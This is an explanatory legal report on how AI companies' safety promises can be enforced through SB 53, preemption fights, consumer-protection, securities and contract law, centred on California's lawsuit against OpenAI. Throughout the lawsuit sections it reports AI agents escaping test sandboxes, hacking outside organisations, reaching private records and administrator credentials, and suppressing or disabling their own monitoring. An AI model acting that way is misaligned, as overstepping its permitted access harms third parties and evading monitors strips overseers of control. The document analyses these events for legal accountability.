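The maximum European fine is, in theory, large enough to deter violations. Even if the chance of enforcement were only 10%, a $600 million fine would make breaking the rules cost $60 million on average. However, the Commission's fines must be proportionate, and it might not impose anything near the maximum for a first offence. A company can also challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel or reduce it.

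A $1 million penalty gives a rich company very little reason to give up a profitable launch, but small penalties can still be useful. A finding that a company broke its own framework would be embarrassing, and the company might change its conduct to avoid another one. SB 53 also forces companies to publish documents that a prosecutor can quote in a case under a different law.

### Will companies promise less?

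The main objection to these laws is that they punish companies for making clear promises, so a sensible lawyer would recommend vague ones. For example, one developer might write that outside experts will test every model for eight weeks, while another promises "appropriate" outside testing. The first would break its framework if it stopped after seven weeks, but the second could stop after two days and argue that this was appropriate.

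Higher penalties could lead companies to write vaguer safety frameworks. Vague wording reduces a company's chance of losing a case, and that protection is worth more when the penalty is larger. If California raised its maximum penalty to $250 million and changed nothing else, companies might mainly respond by hiring lawyers to word their frameworks more carefully.

Some evidence fits the objection, such as the thin framework Anthropic wrote to comply with SB 53 and the vague one OpenAI designated. But companies also weaken promises that they have no legal duty to keep. OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework five months before California enacted SB 53, and Anthropic blamed its competitors, not the law, when it dropped its commitment to pause. Legal risk is probably one cause of vague frameworks, but not the only one.

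A company could publish a vague safety framework for the regulator and a detailed policy for its customers. SB 53 already limits this tactic to some extent, because its ban on false statements also covers statements outside the official framework. The customer policy therefore must not mislead readers about how the company manages catastrophic risk. The company can still drop a promise from the policy, but it cannot claim to be keeping a promise when it is not.

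#### Minimum content

A legislature could require every framework to contain certain promises. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover but sets almost no standard for any of them. For example, a company must describe its approach to outside assessment, and might comply by writing that it hires assessors when it considers them useful. A stricter law could require at least four weeks of outside testing before each release, or a named threshold at which development must stop.

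Choosing the right minimum is difficult. Four weeks may be far too long for a small update and too short for a model with a new and dangerous ability. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year. It could also recommend updates to the content of frameworks, though it isn't required to. The EU avoids much of this problem with its general duty to mitigate systemic risk, which a company cannot escape by writing a weak framework. But that duty creates uncertainty, since a company may learn only after an investigation that its safeguards were inadequate.

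#### Outside audits

Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audit as a move from documents that developers write themselves to independent verification. An auditor can check whether a company did what it promised, but the audit is easy to pass if the promise is vague. Audits therefore do little to make promises more specific unless the auditor can also criticise the framework.

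A fairly simple change would be to require auditors to publish a list of every promise that is too vague to test. A company that might otherwise be content with a vague framework would probably not want an auditor to announce that it had found nothing to audit. The auditor would need some protection, since the company pays the fee and could hire someone friendlier next year. California's new register sets independence standards, which could help if the state enforces them.

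#### Approval of changes

Under Braithwaite's proposal, a regulator would approve the rules before they took effect. The American nuclear industry uses a version of this. An operator can make some changes to its plant and procedures without asking, but needs the regulator's permission for changes that would increase the risk by more than a minimal amount.

A similar rule for AI would let a company strengthen its framework immediately but require approval to weaken it. Some of the changes that critics complain about would have needed approval, and companies could still fix urgent problems without waiting for permission. But a regulator would need staff who understand the technology, and AI companies can pay those people far more than a state can. Companies would also dispute what counts as weakening, for instance if a new framework replaces an outdated test with a better but more lenient one.

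Requiring approval for changes would not ensure that a company's first framework is strong, because companies might submit vague frameworks if they knew they could not easily weaken them later. Approval works best alongside minimum content requirements, so that a company starts with a reasonable promise and cannot quietly abandon it.

### Federal preemption

Preemption is when federal law overrides state law. SB 53 does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, so Congress could override much of the state system. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed such a law.

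In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In December 2025 President Trump tried to limit those laws without Congress through Executive Order 14365, which directed the Justice Department to challenge them in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" ones. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted if they conflict with federal regulation.

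The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can override state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). Its argument is strong because an executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and an agency can preempt state law only with powers that Congress gave it.

Federal pressure can still weaken state laws without a court ruling. Colorado replaced its AI Act with a milder law in May 2026 while xAI and the Justice Department were suing over the original law. In Utah, a Republican lawmaker proposed a bill similar to SB 53, and the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had passed a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House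 Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The most important proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, introduced in the House in July 2026. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on their earlier draft in June. The act covers developers that use more than 10^26 calculations. Section 9(b) would bar states from creating "new substantive obligations" for AI developers on incident reporting, outside audits or openness about risks, which make up most of what the three state laws require. The word "new" might protect existing state laws, but companies would have good reason to argue that it does not.

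On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption". This lets states set stricter rules than the federal ones but not weaker ones, as with the national minimum wage. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes.

A floor is harder to apply to safety laws than to wages. A federal law might require annual audits but allow penalties of only $500,000, while SB 53 requires no audits but allows penalties of $1 million. A company could argue that SB 53 is less protective overall, and California could reply that its penalties are more protective. The bill would need to specify whether a court should compare the laws as a whole or provision by provision.

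Industry groups want a single national standard. At a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that inconsistent state rules are especially expensive for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That worry is reasonable for AI law in general but weaker for the three frontier laws, because they share a template and their framework duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. Doug Fiefia, the lawmaker behind the Utah bill, objected to a three-year freeze on state laws because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

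Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, so Congress is more likely to set a minimum standard than to ban stronger state laws. But they will have only 56 of the 100 Senate seats, and most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. Trump could also veto any bill that passes. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January, two days before the new Congress meets.

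## Legal action over false safety claims

SB 53 requires large developers to keep the promises in their official safety frameworks, but companies also make safety promises in joint pledges, blog posts and sales brochures. Consumer-protection law covers many of these because it applies to most of what a business tells the public about its products and practices. A bakery doesn't have to advertise its bread as nut-free, but if it does and the bread contains nuts, the state can take it to court.

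Nobody can sue a developer merely for ignoring a voluntary AI safety pledge such as the Seoul commitments. But if its sales team tries to win a hospital's business by falsely claiming that the company has met all of those commitments, that is a deceptive practice.

### What makes a safety claim deceptive

The main federal law is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under its 1983 policy statement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) must show that a company's statement, omission or practice is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably. The statement, omission or practice must also be material, meaning that it is likely to affect what customers buy or do. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone or that anyone lost money.

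The FTC's case against the video-calling company Zoom is a simple example. Zoom advertised end-to-end encryption, which should mean that only the people in a meeting can decode it. According to the FTC, Zoom held keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Zoom's encryption claim was specific, a reasonable customer would have believed it, and people choose a service for private meetings partly for its security. Zoom settled in 2020 without paying a fine, but it had to adopt a security programme and let outside assessors check it.

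An omission counts as deceptive if it makes a true statement misleading. For example, a developer might write that its models refuse to help hackers, without mentioning that it removes this protection during testing. This could mislead a customer who thinks the statement covers every model the company runs, but not one who only wants to know how the released product behaves.

Most states have similar laws. Under California's Unfair Competition Law, the attorney general has to show that a statement is likely to deceive members of the public, but doesn't have to prove that any customer believed it.

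In a case about testing, the hardest thing to prove may be that the statement was material. Somebody who pays for a chatbot to draft emails may not care how the company contains models she will never use, but a bank that connects the company's agents to its own systems would probably care a great deal.

Customers may also care about how a company makes its products. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), Nike was sued over press releases and letters defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The Supreme Court of California held that a claimant could sue over such statements under consumer law, even though they were not about the shoes themselves. The parties settled before any court decided whether the statements were false. An AI company's claims about its test environments are similar to Nike's claims about its factories.

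### Facts, promises and vague praise

The table shows how the wording of a safety claim affects what an enforcer has to prove.

| Statement | Kind of statement | What would make it deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| "Our test machines have no internet access" | Present practice | A test machine had internet access |
| "Outside experts will test every new model for eight weeks" | Promise | The company never meant to do this, or kept advertising it after deciding not to |
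| "Outside experts tested this model for eight weeks" | Past conduct | The tests were shorter or never happened |
| "We take safety extremely seriously" | Vague praise | Almost nothing, unless the surrounding text turns it into a specific claim |

A sincere promise that a company later breaks is hard to challenge because it was not false when the company made it. To show that the company never meant to keep its promise, an enforcer might point to a budget with no money for the promised tests. If the company did mean to keep it, the enforcer needs to find out when managers changed their minds and whether the promise stayed on the website afterwards.

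The FTC has sometimes taken a stricter view of broken promises. In 2004 it accused Gateway Learning, which sold a reading programme for children, of renting out customers' personal information after promising not to. The company had also rewritten its privacy policy and applied the new version to information it already held. AI companies also rewrite their safety frameworks, but few of their customers have given up anything in return for a safety pledge, as Gateway's customers did when they gave the company their information under the old policy. A business that signed a three-year contract because a developer promised to pause dangerous work would have a better argument than most AI customers if the developer broke that promise.

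Lawyers call vague praise "puffery", and courts rarely punish it because reasonable customers don't rely on it. OpenAI's June 2026 claim to have its "most robust safety stack to date" is a borderline case. "Robust" is vague, but the claim also compares the safeguards with OpenAI's earlier ones, which an expert could test.

### California v. OpenAI

California's lawsuit will test these rules on an AI company's statements about how it contains its models. The state filed its complaint in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The complaint is 31 pages long, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). California claims that OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC broke the Unfair Competition Law and created a public nuisance, but it still has to prove its allegations.

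#### The statements about testing

The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight. OpenAI also allegedly claimed that it monitored its models robustly and used sandboxes, or isolated test environments, that were secure enough to contain them.

OpenAI's alleged claim of constant oversight is probably the easiest to disprove, because an investigator can check it against the company's records. The state alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escapes in the weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI has admitted not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

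A claim that a sandbox is secure is closer to an opinion, since an engineer may honestly believe it and be wrong. But an opinion can still mislead if the company knows facts that contradict it. IBTimes UK reports an allegation that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data from Australian government websites in June, a month before the attack. If OpenAI knew of such access at the time and kept describing its sandboxes as secure, the state's case would be much stronger.

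OpenAI's best defence may be the exact wording of its statements. "Strict control" and "constant oversight" come from the state's summary, and a court will want to see what OpenAI wrote, when, and about which models. If OpenAI wrote only that it monitors how customers use ChatGPT, a failure in a research test would not make that statement false.

The dates also limit how California can use later discoveries. According to the Associated Press, the complaint cites OpenAI's report in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. That report doesn't prove that a statement OpenAI made in the spring was false, but it would be more useful as evidence against a later claim that the monitoring now works.

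#### Internal policies and Senate Bill 53

California also alleges that OpenAI failed to comply with its own internal policies. Breaking an internal policy doesn't in itself deceive customers, who have never seen it. But the policies could help California show that OpenAI misled customers if it told them that it followed strict safety rules. They could also be evidence that OpenAI's managers knew what good safety practice required.

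It is less clear whether California is relying on SB 53. Neither IBTimes UK nor *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) mentions the law. The state could still include a breach of SB 53 in its unfair-competition claim as an unlawful practice. It would have to prove the breach, but it could then ask for an injunction as well as penalties.

#### The public nuisance claim

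According to IBTimes UK, California argues that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal category that typically covers harms such as factory fumes drifting over a town. The state says unsafe tests put internet users, companies and public bodies at a risk greater than any benefit to society. This claim doesn't depend on what OpenAI told anyone, so it could succeed even if the court found every safety statement true or too vague to be deceptive.

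The other incidents matter because the state has to show a danger to the community as a whole, not just to Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the complaint lists earlier cases involving RubyGems, a repository of software code, and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia. The state also alleges that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employee records with names, birth dates and addresses. In another incident, agents allegedly gained administrator access to the system that stores OpenAI's own passwords and keys.

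Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law should apply. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes when they knew it was dangerous. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, partly because it did not want nuisance law to cover the sale of lawful products. That ruling doesn't bind California's courts. OpenAI's case is also closer to the factory than to either of these cases, because OpenAI was running the agents itself, while a paint or drug company loses control of its product when it sells it.

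OpenAI could argue that the danger has passed. *‘Autonomous’ Hacking of Hugging Face Prompts CA to Sue OpenAI* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the company announced in August that it was creating more isolated sandboxes, restricting internet access and spending more computing power on monitoring its models' reasoning. The court would have to decide whether these measures work. OpenAI's October report of agents disabling their monitoring suggests that at least some of the danger remained.

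#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem since the attack, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Smalley adds that OpenAI pointed to a technical report, an independent report it had commissioned, warnings to affected organisations and a framework for disclosing further incidents. These steps might persuade a judge to reduce the penalties or order fewer changes, but they don't answer the claim that OpenAI misled people before the attack.

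Pusateri's objection that the suit singles out OpenAI for an industry-wide problem has some support. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them, according to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026). But OpenAI would still have misled people if it had the same weakness as its rivals and assured the public that it did not.

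The two sides also dispute how far OpenAI has cooperated. The state complains that OpenAI's answers to its subpoenas revealed little, while Pusateri said the company had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to. KPBS also reports an allegation that OpenAI discouraged employees from speaking up about safety. If true, the state may have struggled to get evidence from staff as well as from the company.

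The case was still at an early stage in the last week of November. On 22 November Attorney General Rob Bonta defended the suit in his newsletter, writing that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). A defendant in California normally has 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint. OpenAI could answer the allegations one by one or file a demurrer, arguing that the claims would fail even if every alleged fact were true.

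#### How a court would count the violations

California is asking for a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. At that rate, one defendant would have to commit 100,000 violations to owe $250 million, the amount that would have made keeping the promise worthwhile in the earlier example of a company skipping eight weeks of testing. The table shows how the total penalty depends on what counts as one violation.

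| What the court counts | Number of violations | Maximum penalty for one defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Each misleading statement, if there are 20 | 20 | $50,000 |
| Each loss of control, if there are 80 | 80 | $200,000 |
| Each customer who read a misleading statement, if there are 100,000 | 100,000 | $250 million |
| Each customer who read a misleading statement, if there are a million | 1,000,000 | $2.5 billion |

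If both OpenAI companies were liable for every violation, these amounts would double.

California courts have sometimes counted violations in a way that produces very large penalties. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the trial judge counted each communication, such as a brochure, as a violation and set a penalty of $1,250 for each. An appeals court upheld $302 million of the total but removed about $42 million for conversations with sales staff, because the state had no evidence of what the staff had said.

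California would similarly need evidence of which statements reached OpenAI's customers. Millions of people use ChatGPT, but few may have read a blog post or technical report about test environments. Even if the state proved many violations, the judge could set a penalty far below the $2,500 maximum for each one.

#### Why an injunction may matter more

A $250 million penalty would be less than 0.02% of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was seeking in September, but an injunction could force the company to change how it works. California's suit would require OpenAI to implement monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

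Such an injunction would be much harder to abandon than a voluntary pledge, because OpenAI can rewrite its safety framework but would need the court's permission to change the order. If it broke the order, it could be in contempt and owe up to $6,000 for each intentional violation, with each day of a continuing violation counting separately. That daily amount is small for a company of OpenAI's size, so the threat of contempt and closer supervision by the judge would probably matter more.

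The order's effect would depend on its wording. If it only banned false safety claims, OpenAI could comply by deleting the claims and testing its models as before. An order to use "secure" environments would lead to another dispute over what "secure" means. The judge could instead require that no test of hacking ability runs on a machine with an internet connection, and that a named team can stop any test immediately. But a fixed technical rule could soon be out of date, and most judges are not computer security experts. The court might therefore appoint an independent monitor to check compliance and recommend changes.

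An injunction would also bind only OpenAI. If it slowed the company's testing, rivals with similar problems could gain an advantage. Pusateri's complaint about being singled out is therefore more persuasive against an injunction than as a defence to the deception claim.

### Other investigations and lawsuits

Fifteen attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter in August, which makes it harder for the company to claim later that it didn't know about the states' concerns. Alabama has also issued a subpoena. At least eight states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's alleged harm to users, according to the Associated Press. Florida's suit includes a deceptive-practices claim.

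An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. An investigation does not mean that the agency has found a violation, and the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. It can obtain an order, which often lasts 20 years, and then seek penalties if the company breaks it. The penalties can be large. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 after the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 order on privacy.

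In late September, a public-interest law nonprofit sued OpenAI in a California state court over the Hugging Face attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The nonprofit alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control and lacked proper safeguards.

To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, the nonprofit has to show that it lost money or property, which is hard for an organisation that the agents never attacked. A 2023 ruling by the Supreme Court of California, *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, may help, because it allows an organisation to count staff time and other resources diverted to respond to a threat to its mission. The cost of preparing the lawsuit doesn't count. A group that had already spent months helping businesses defend themselves against AI agents would therefore have a better chance than one whose main response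 was to sue.

### Claims by investors

Investors may instead complain that a false safety claim led them to pay too much for their shares. Under Rule 10b-5, the main federal anti-fraud rule, they must prove that the company intentionally or recklessly made a material misstatement or misleading omission, that they relied on the misstatement, and that it caused their loss.

Intent or recklessness is often the hardest part of a fraud case to prove. If a press officer carelessly repeats an old claim that all test machines are offline, the state might have a deception case, but an investor would probably not have a fraud case. She would need stronger evidence, such as an email warning the chief executive that the machines were online, sent a week before he told investors they were offline.

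A company that isn't listed on a stock market, such as OpenAI, can still face these claims, but it has relatively few investors. Many of them can ask for private information before they invest, and each generally has to prove that she relied on the false claim. Going public would increase the company's exposure. Buyers could sue over a material misstatement in the offering documents without having to prove intent or recklessness. The company would also have to publish regular reports, each of which could contain a mistake about safety. And when shares trade on an efficient public market, courts usually presume that the price reflects the company's public statements, so investors who never read the safety claim can join a class action.

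These claims could be large. Suppose a listed company worth $1.4 trillion says its models have never escaped during tests, then announces that they have done so repeatedly. Its shares fall by 5%, reducing its market value by $70 billion. Investors who bought 2% of the shares while the false claim was inflating the price, and who still hold them, could have lost about $1.4 billion. That is more than five times the $250 million penalty for 100,000 violations of California's law.

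A listed company's safety promises would have some protection, because federal law protects many statements about the future that come with meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. This protection doesn't cover initial public offerings or false statements about the present. A warning can also mislead if it describes a problem as merely possible when it has already happened. Shareholders accused Alphabet of this after Google found a flaw that had exposed users' data but did not disclose it in its next reports. A federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2021, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. An AI company would face a similar claim if it warned investors that its agents "could" escape when it knew that they already had.

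#### SolarWinds' security statement

The closest precedent for an AI company's claims about containment may be the case of SolarWinds, an American software company. In December 2020 it emerged that hackers linked to Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to one of its products. Up to 18,000 customers had installed the updates. SolarWinds had claimed in a Security Statement on its website that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to its systems.

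The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces federal investor-protection law, sued SolarWinds and its head of information security in October 2023. It alleged that internal documents showed the company knew the Security Statement on its website was false. In July 2024 a federal judge in New York dismissed most of the case. He ruled that general praise of the company's security in press releases, blog posts and podcasts was too vague to support a fraud claim, but he allowed the claim over the Security Statement to continue. SolarWinds had written the statement for customers, but investors could read it too.

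The ruling suggests that investors could bring a fraud claim against an AI company over a technical page about test environments, even if the company never mentioned the page to them. It also suggests that saying "we are committed to security" carries much less legal risk than listing the controls the company uses. However, the ruling came from one trial judge deciding whether the case could continue, so it does not bind other courts.

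The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, before trial, and no court decided whether the Security Statement was false. SolarWinds paid no penalty. The agency said its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases. In 2022, SolarWinds had settled an investor class action over similar claims for $26 million.

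## Safety promises made enforceable by agreement

A company that sincerely promises to test its models and later breaks the promise may not have deceived anybody, so consumer-protection law may not help. Contract law could fill this gap, although most AI safety pledges are not contracts. In a contract claim, the claimant mainly has to show that the company agreed to do something and did not do it, whether or not the company was sincere.

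### Why a pledge is usually not a contract

If a man announces at a street party that he will repaint his neighbours' fences and then changes his mind, a court would not make him do it. None of the neighbours gave or promised him anything in return, he never said which fences he meant or when he would start, and it is unclear who would have the right to complain.

AI safety pledges are hard to enforce as contracts. The White House gave some good publicity to the companies that signed its 2023 commitments, but it did not offer it in exchange for their promises. Much of the wording is too vague for a judge to say what would count as a breach. The companies also made their pledges to the public at large, so no particular person has a right to enforce them.

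Paying customers have a better argument, because they could argue that the safety framework was part of what they bought. Courts have disagreed about similar claims over privacy policies. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Northwest Airlines gave passenger records to NASA for security research, despite a privacy statement on its website. A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed the passengers' contract claim in 2004, partly because broad statements of company policy are not usually contracts and partly because the passengers did not claim to have read the privacy statement. Other courts have let such claims proceed, especially when the company's terms of service included the policy.

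### Relying on a promise

A court can sometimes enforce a promise without a contract if someone reasonably relied on it and suffered a loss. In 1982 Dan Cohen, a political consultant, gave two Minnesota newspapers damaging documents about a candidate after their reporters promised not to name him. The newspapers named him anyway, and he lost his job. The Minnesota Supreme Court decided that the promise was not a contract, but in 1992 it upheld a $200,000 award because Cohen had relied on the promise.

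A bank might try this argument with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Suppose it relies on the safeguards promised in the framework and spends $3 million connecting its systems to a model, then has to disconnect them after learning that OpenAI skipped those safeguards. The bank would first need a clear promise, but the framework calls its safeguards "guidelines" and lets the chief executive accept remaining risks. OpenAI could also argue that it was unreasonable for the bank to rely on a document that OpenAI can rewrite at any time. The bank would have a better chance with a promise like xAI's, which set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a test. Even then, it might recover only the $3 million, not the profits it expected.

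Hugging Face could use this argument only if it had acted on OpenAI's promises, for example by leaving out a security measure. A government might claim that it postponed a law because companies had pledged to behave well, but it would be very hard to prove why a legislature did not pass a bill, or to put a value on the delay.

### Rights for third parties

If a woman pays a builder to repair her father's roof, her father may be able to sue over bad work even though he never signed the contract. In *Goonewardene v. ADP* (2019), the Supreme Court of California held that an outsider who would benefit from a contract can enforce it only if providing that benefit was a motivating purpose of the people who signed it. Letting the outsider sue must also fit the aims of the contract.

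A published safety framework is not itself a contract that an outsider can enforce. A hospital could change that by requiring, in its contract with a developer, that the developer follow its own framework. If the developer's AI agents then hacked another company, that company would have to show that the hospital meant the contract to protect it too. The developer would reply, probably successfully, that the hospital was protecting only itself and its patients.

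Promises to a government are also hard for outsiders to enforce. In *Martinez v. Socoma Companies* (1974), businesses had promised to hire unemployed residents of East Los Angeles in return for federal money. The residents sued when the businesses did not provide the jobs, and California's Supreme Court held that only the government could enforce the promise.

### OpenAI's agreements with two states

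The strongest example of a binding AI safety promise comes from OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose the deal, which gave both officials bargaining power. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum with the company agreeing not to object, provided that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, issued a statement of no objection on similar conditions, listed in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

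#### The safety committee

Both agreements rely on the Safety and Security Committee, a group of directors on the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent. The committee oversees the safety of model development and release. It can require precautions, including halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. California's memorandum also requires a contract between the nonprofit and the for-profit company that gives the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

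The approval right matters more than the power to halt a release in a case like the Hugging Face attack, because that attack happened during a test and involved a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. However, OpenAI has not published the contract, so outsiders cannot tell whether a dangerous test needs the committee's approval.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, may not sit on the for-profit company's board, which gives him some independence, but he can attend its meetings and receives the same information as its directors. OpenAI also had to have another director who serves only on the nonprofit's board within a year of the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the restructuring, checked each commitment in September 2026, about a month before the deadline, and reported that OpenAI had not named this director.

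The for-profit company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not its shareholders' profits, when they make decisions about safety. A state would struggle to prove that a director broke this rule. The mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, so a director who approved a rushed test could say that faster progress would help humanity. The rule also applies only to directors, and employees make most decisions about individual tests.

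#### Notice, duration and remedies

OpenAI must give California 21 days' written notice before the nonprofit agrees to certain changes, such as transferring control of the for-profit company or moving either headquarters out of the state. It must also give advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, but with no set number of days. Senior managers must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter, and OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations before those meetings. But the memorandum sets no deadline for telling the attorney general that OpenAI's agents have hacked another company.

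California's memorandum has no expiry date and ends only if both sides agree in writing. One important protection, the nonprofit's control of the for-profit company, could end sooner, because the nonprofit's board can decide to give up the special class of shares that provides it. The notice rule would probably give the attorney general three weeks to respond, but the memorandum does not give him a veto, so he would have to rely on his general powers over charities to block the decision.

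Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the California memorandum, and they must take disputes to San Francisco Superior Court. After *Martinez*, Hugging Face would have little chance of enforcing it. In Delaware, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", but this does not give those beneficiaries a right to sue for themselves.

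California's memorandum sets no penalty for a breach. Damages would be hard to calculate because the state may have lost no money, so the state's most useful remedy would be a court order requiring OpenAI to do what it promised. Such an order could, for example, restore the committee's access to information, but it could not undo an attack.

#### What has happened since the attack

The committee seems to use its powers. In May 2026, two months before the attack, Kolter testified that it had formally requested two delays to models and had caused others by asking for more information. OpenAI has said that the committee is overseeing its investigation of the attack.

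Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee heard beforehand. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that they did not need to stop it. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. The committee's approval right was of little use if nobody told it, and if somebody did, the state would want to know why the tests continued.

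The committee may also lack the people to follow such events closely. Its members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence of staff dedicated to helping the nonprofit oversee the company. It calls OpenAI "potentially noncompliant" with its duty to give the nonprofit enough resources. That is a cautious judgement from a group that opposed the restructuring. OpenAI could answer it by publishing how many staff do this work.

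Both states have investigated. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in September that his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start", according to Shopifreaks. On 2 November, Baker (2026) reported in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* that Delaware had served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI. But neither state is publicly known to have sued for breach of its agreement. IBTimes UK describes California's November lawsuit as relying on other laws, so the state's agreement remains untested in court.

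### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows what can happen when a promise has no clear enforcer. Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years as a nonprofit. He later sued the company, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, alleging that they "stole a charity" by moving to a for-profit structure. He asked the court to make OpenAI pay more than $130 billion to its nonprofit arm, remove both executives and undo the restructuring (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*).

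People who give money to a charity usually cannot sue over how it uses the money, unless their gift came with conditions. OpenAI's lawyers said that Musk's donations had no conditions and that no binding agreement required the company to remain purely nonprofit, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Refuses to Accept OpenAI Lawsuit Defeat* (2026). The state usually enforces a charity's purposes. A petition published by the San Francisco Foundation cites *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons* (1964) for the California attorney general's power to do so. The same ruling allowed some of a charity's own trustees to sue, but Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018.

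On 18 May 2026 an advisory jury in Oakland deliberated for about 90 minutes and found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding, so the court never decided whether OpenAI had broken a founding promise. Musk had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. IBTimes Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) reports that the cut-off dates for his three claims fell between August 2021 and August 2022. Musk argued that he understood the full change only in 2023, but the jury found that he had known of the relevant conduct as early as 2021.

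Time limits on lawsuits are a particular problem when a company abandons a promise gradually. The first small change may give people little to sue over, and the deadline may have passed by the time there is a serious breach. OpenAI could also present Musk's lawsuit as an attack by a rival, because he ran a competing company, xAI.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. IBTimes Australia reports an appeal already under way, but that one is xAI's, in a separate trade secrets case.

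The evidence from the trial may still be useful to California, because Bonta agreed not to object only on condition that OpenAI had not left out any material facts. In May a coalition of more than 50 organisations claimed that OpenAI might have done so and asked him to revisit the deal, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). The coalition asked for an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets and a review of its governance, which would be less drastic than undoing the completed restructuring.

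### Government purchasing contracts

A government can also obtain safety promises when it buys AI. An agency might pay a developer $20 million for access to a model on condition that the developer keeps its hacking tests offline. If the developer breaks the condition, the agency can claim compensation for its loss or end the contract.

The developer would face much greater liability if it knowingly hid the breach while continuing to bill the government. Under the federal False Claims Act, it could owe three times the government's loss plus a penalty for each false claim. If the service was worth $5 million less without the promised precaution, the developer could owe $15 million before penalties. The precaution must have been material to the government's decision to pay. A whistleblower can bring the case on the government's behalf and keep part of the money.

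In July 2025, Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies gene-sequencing machines with weak cybersecurity. The government argued that Illumina's claims were false whether or not anybody had hacked the machines. The same reasoning could apply to an AI company that promises secure testing.

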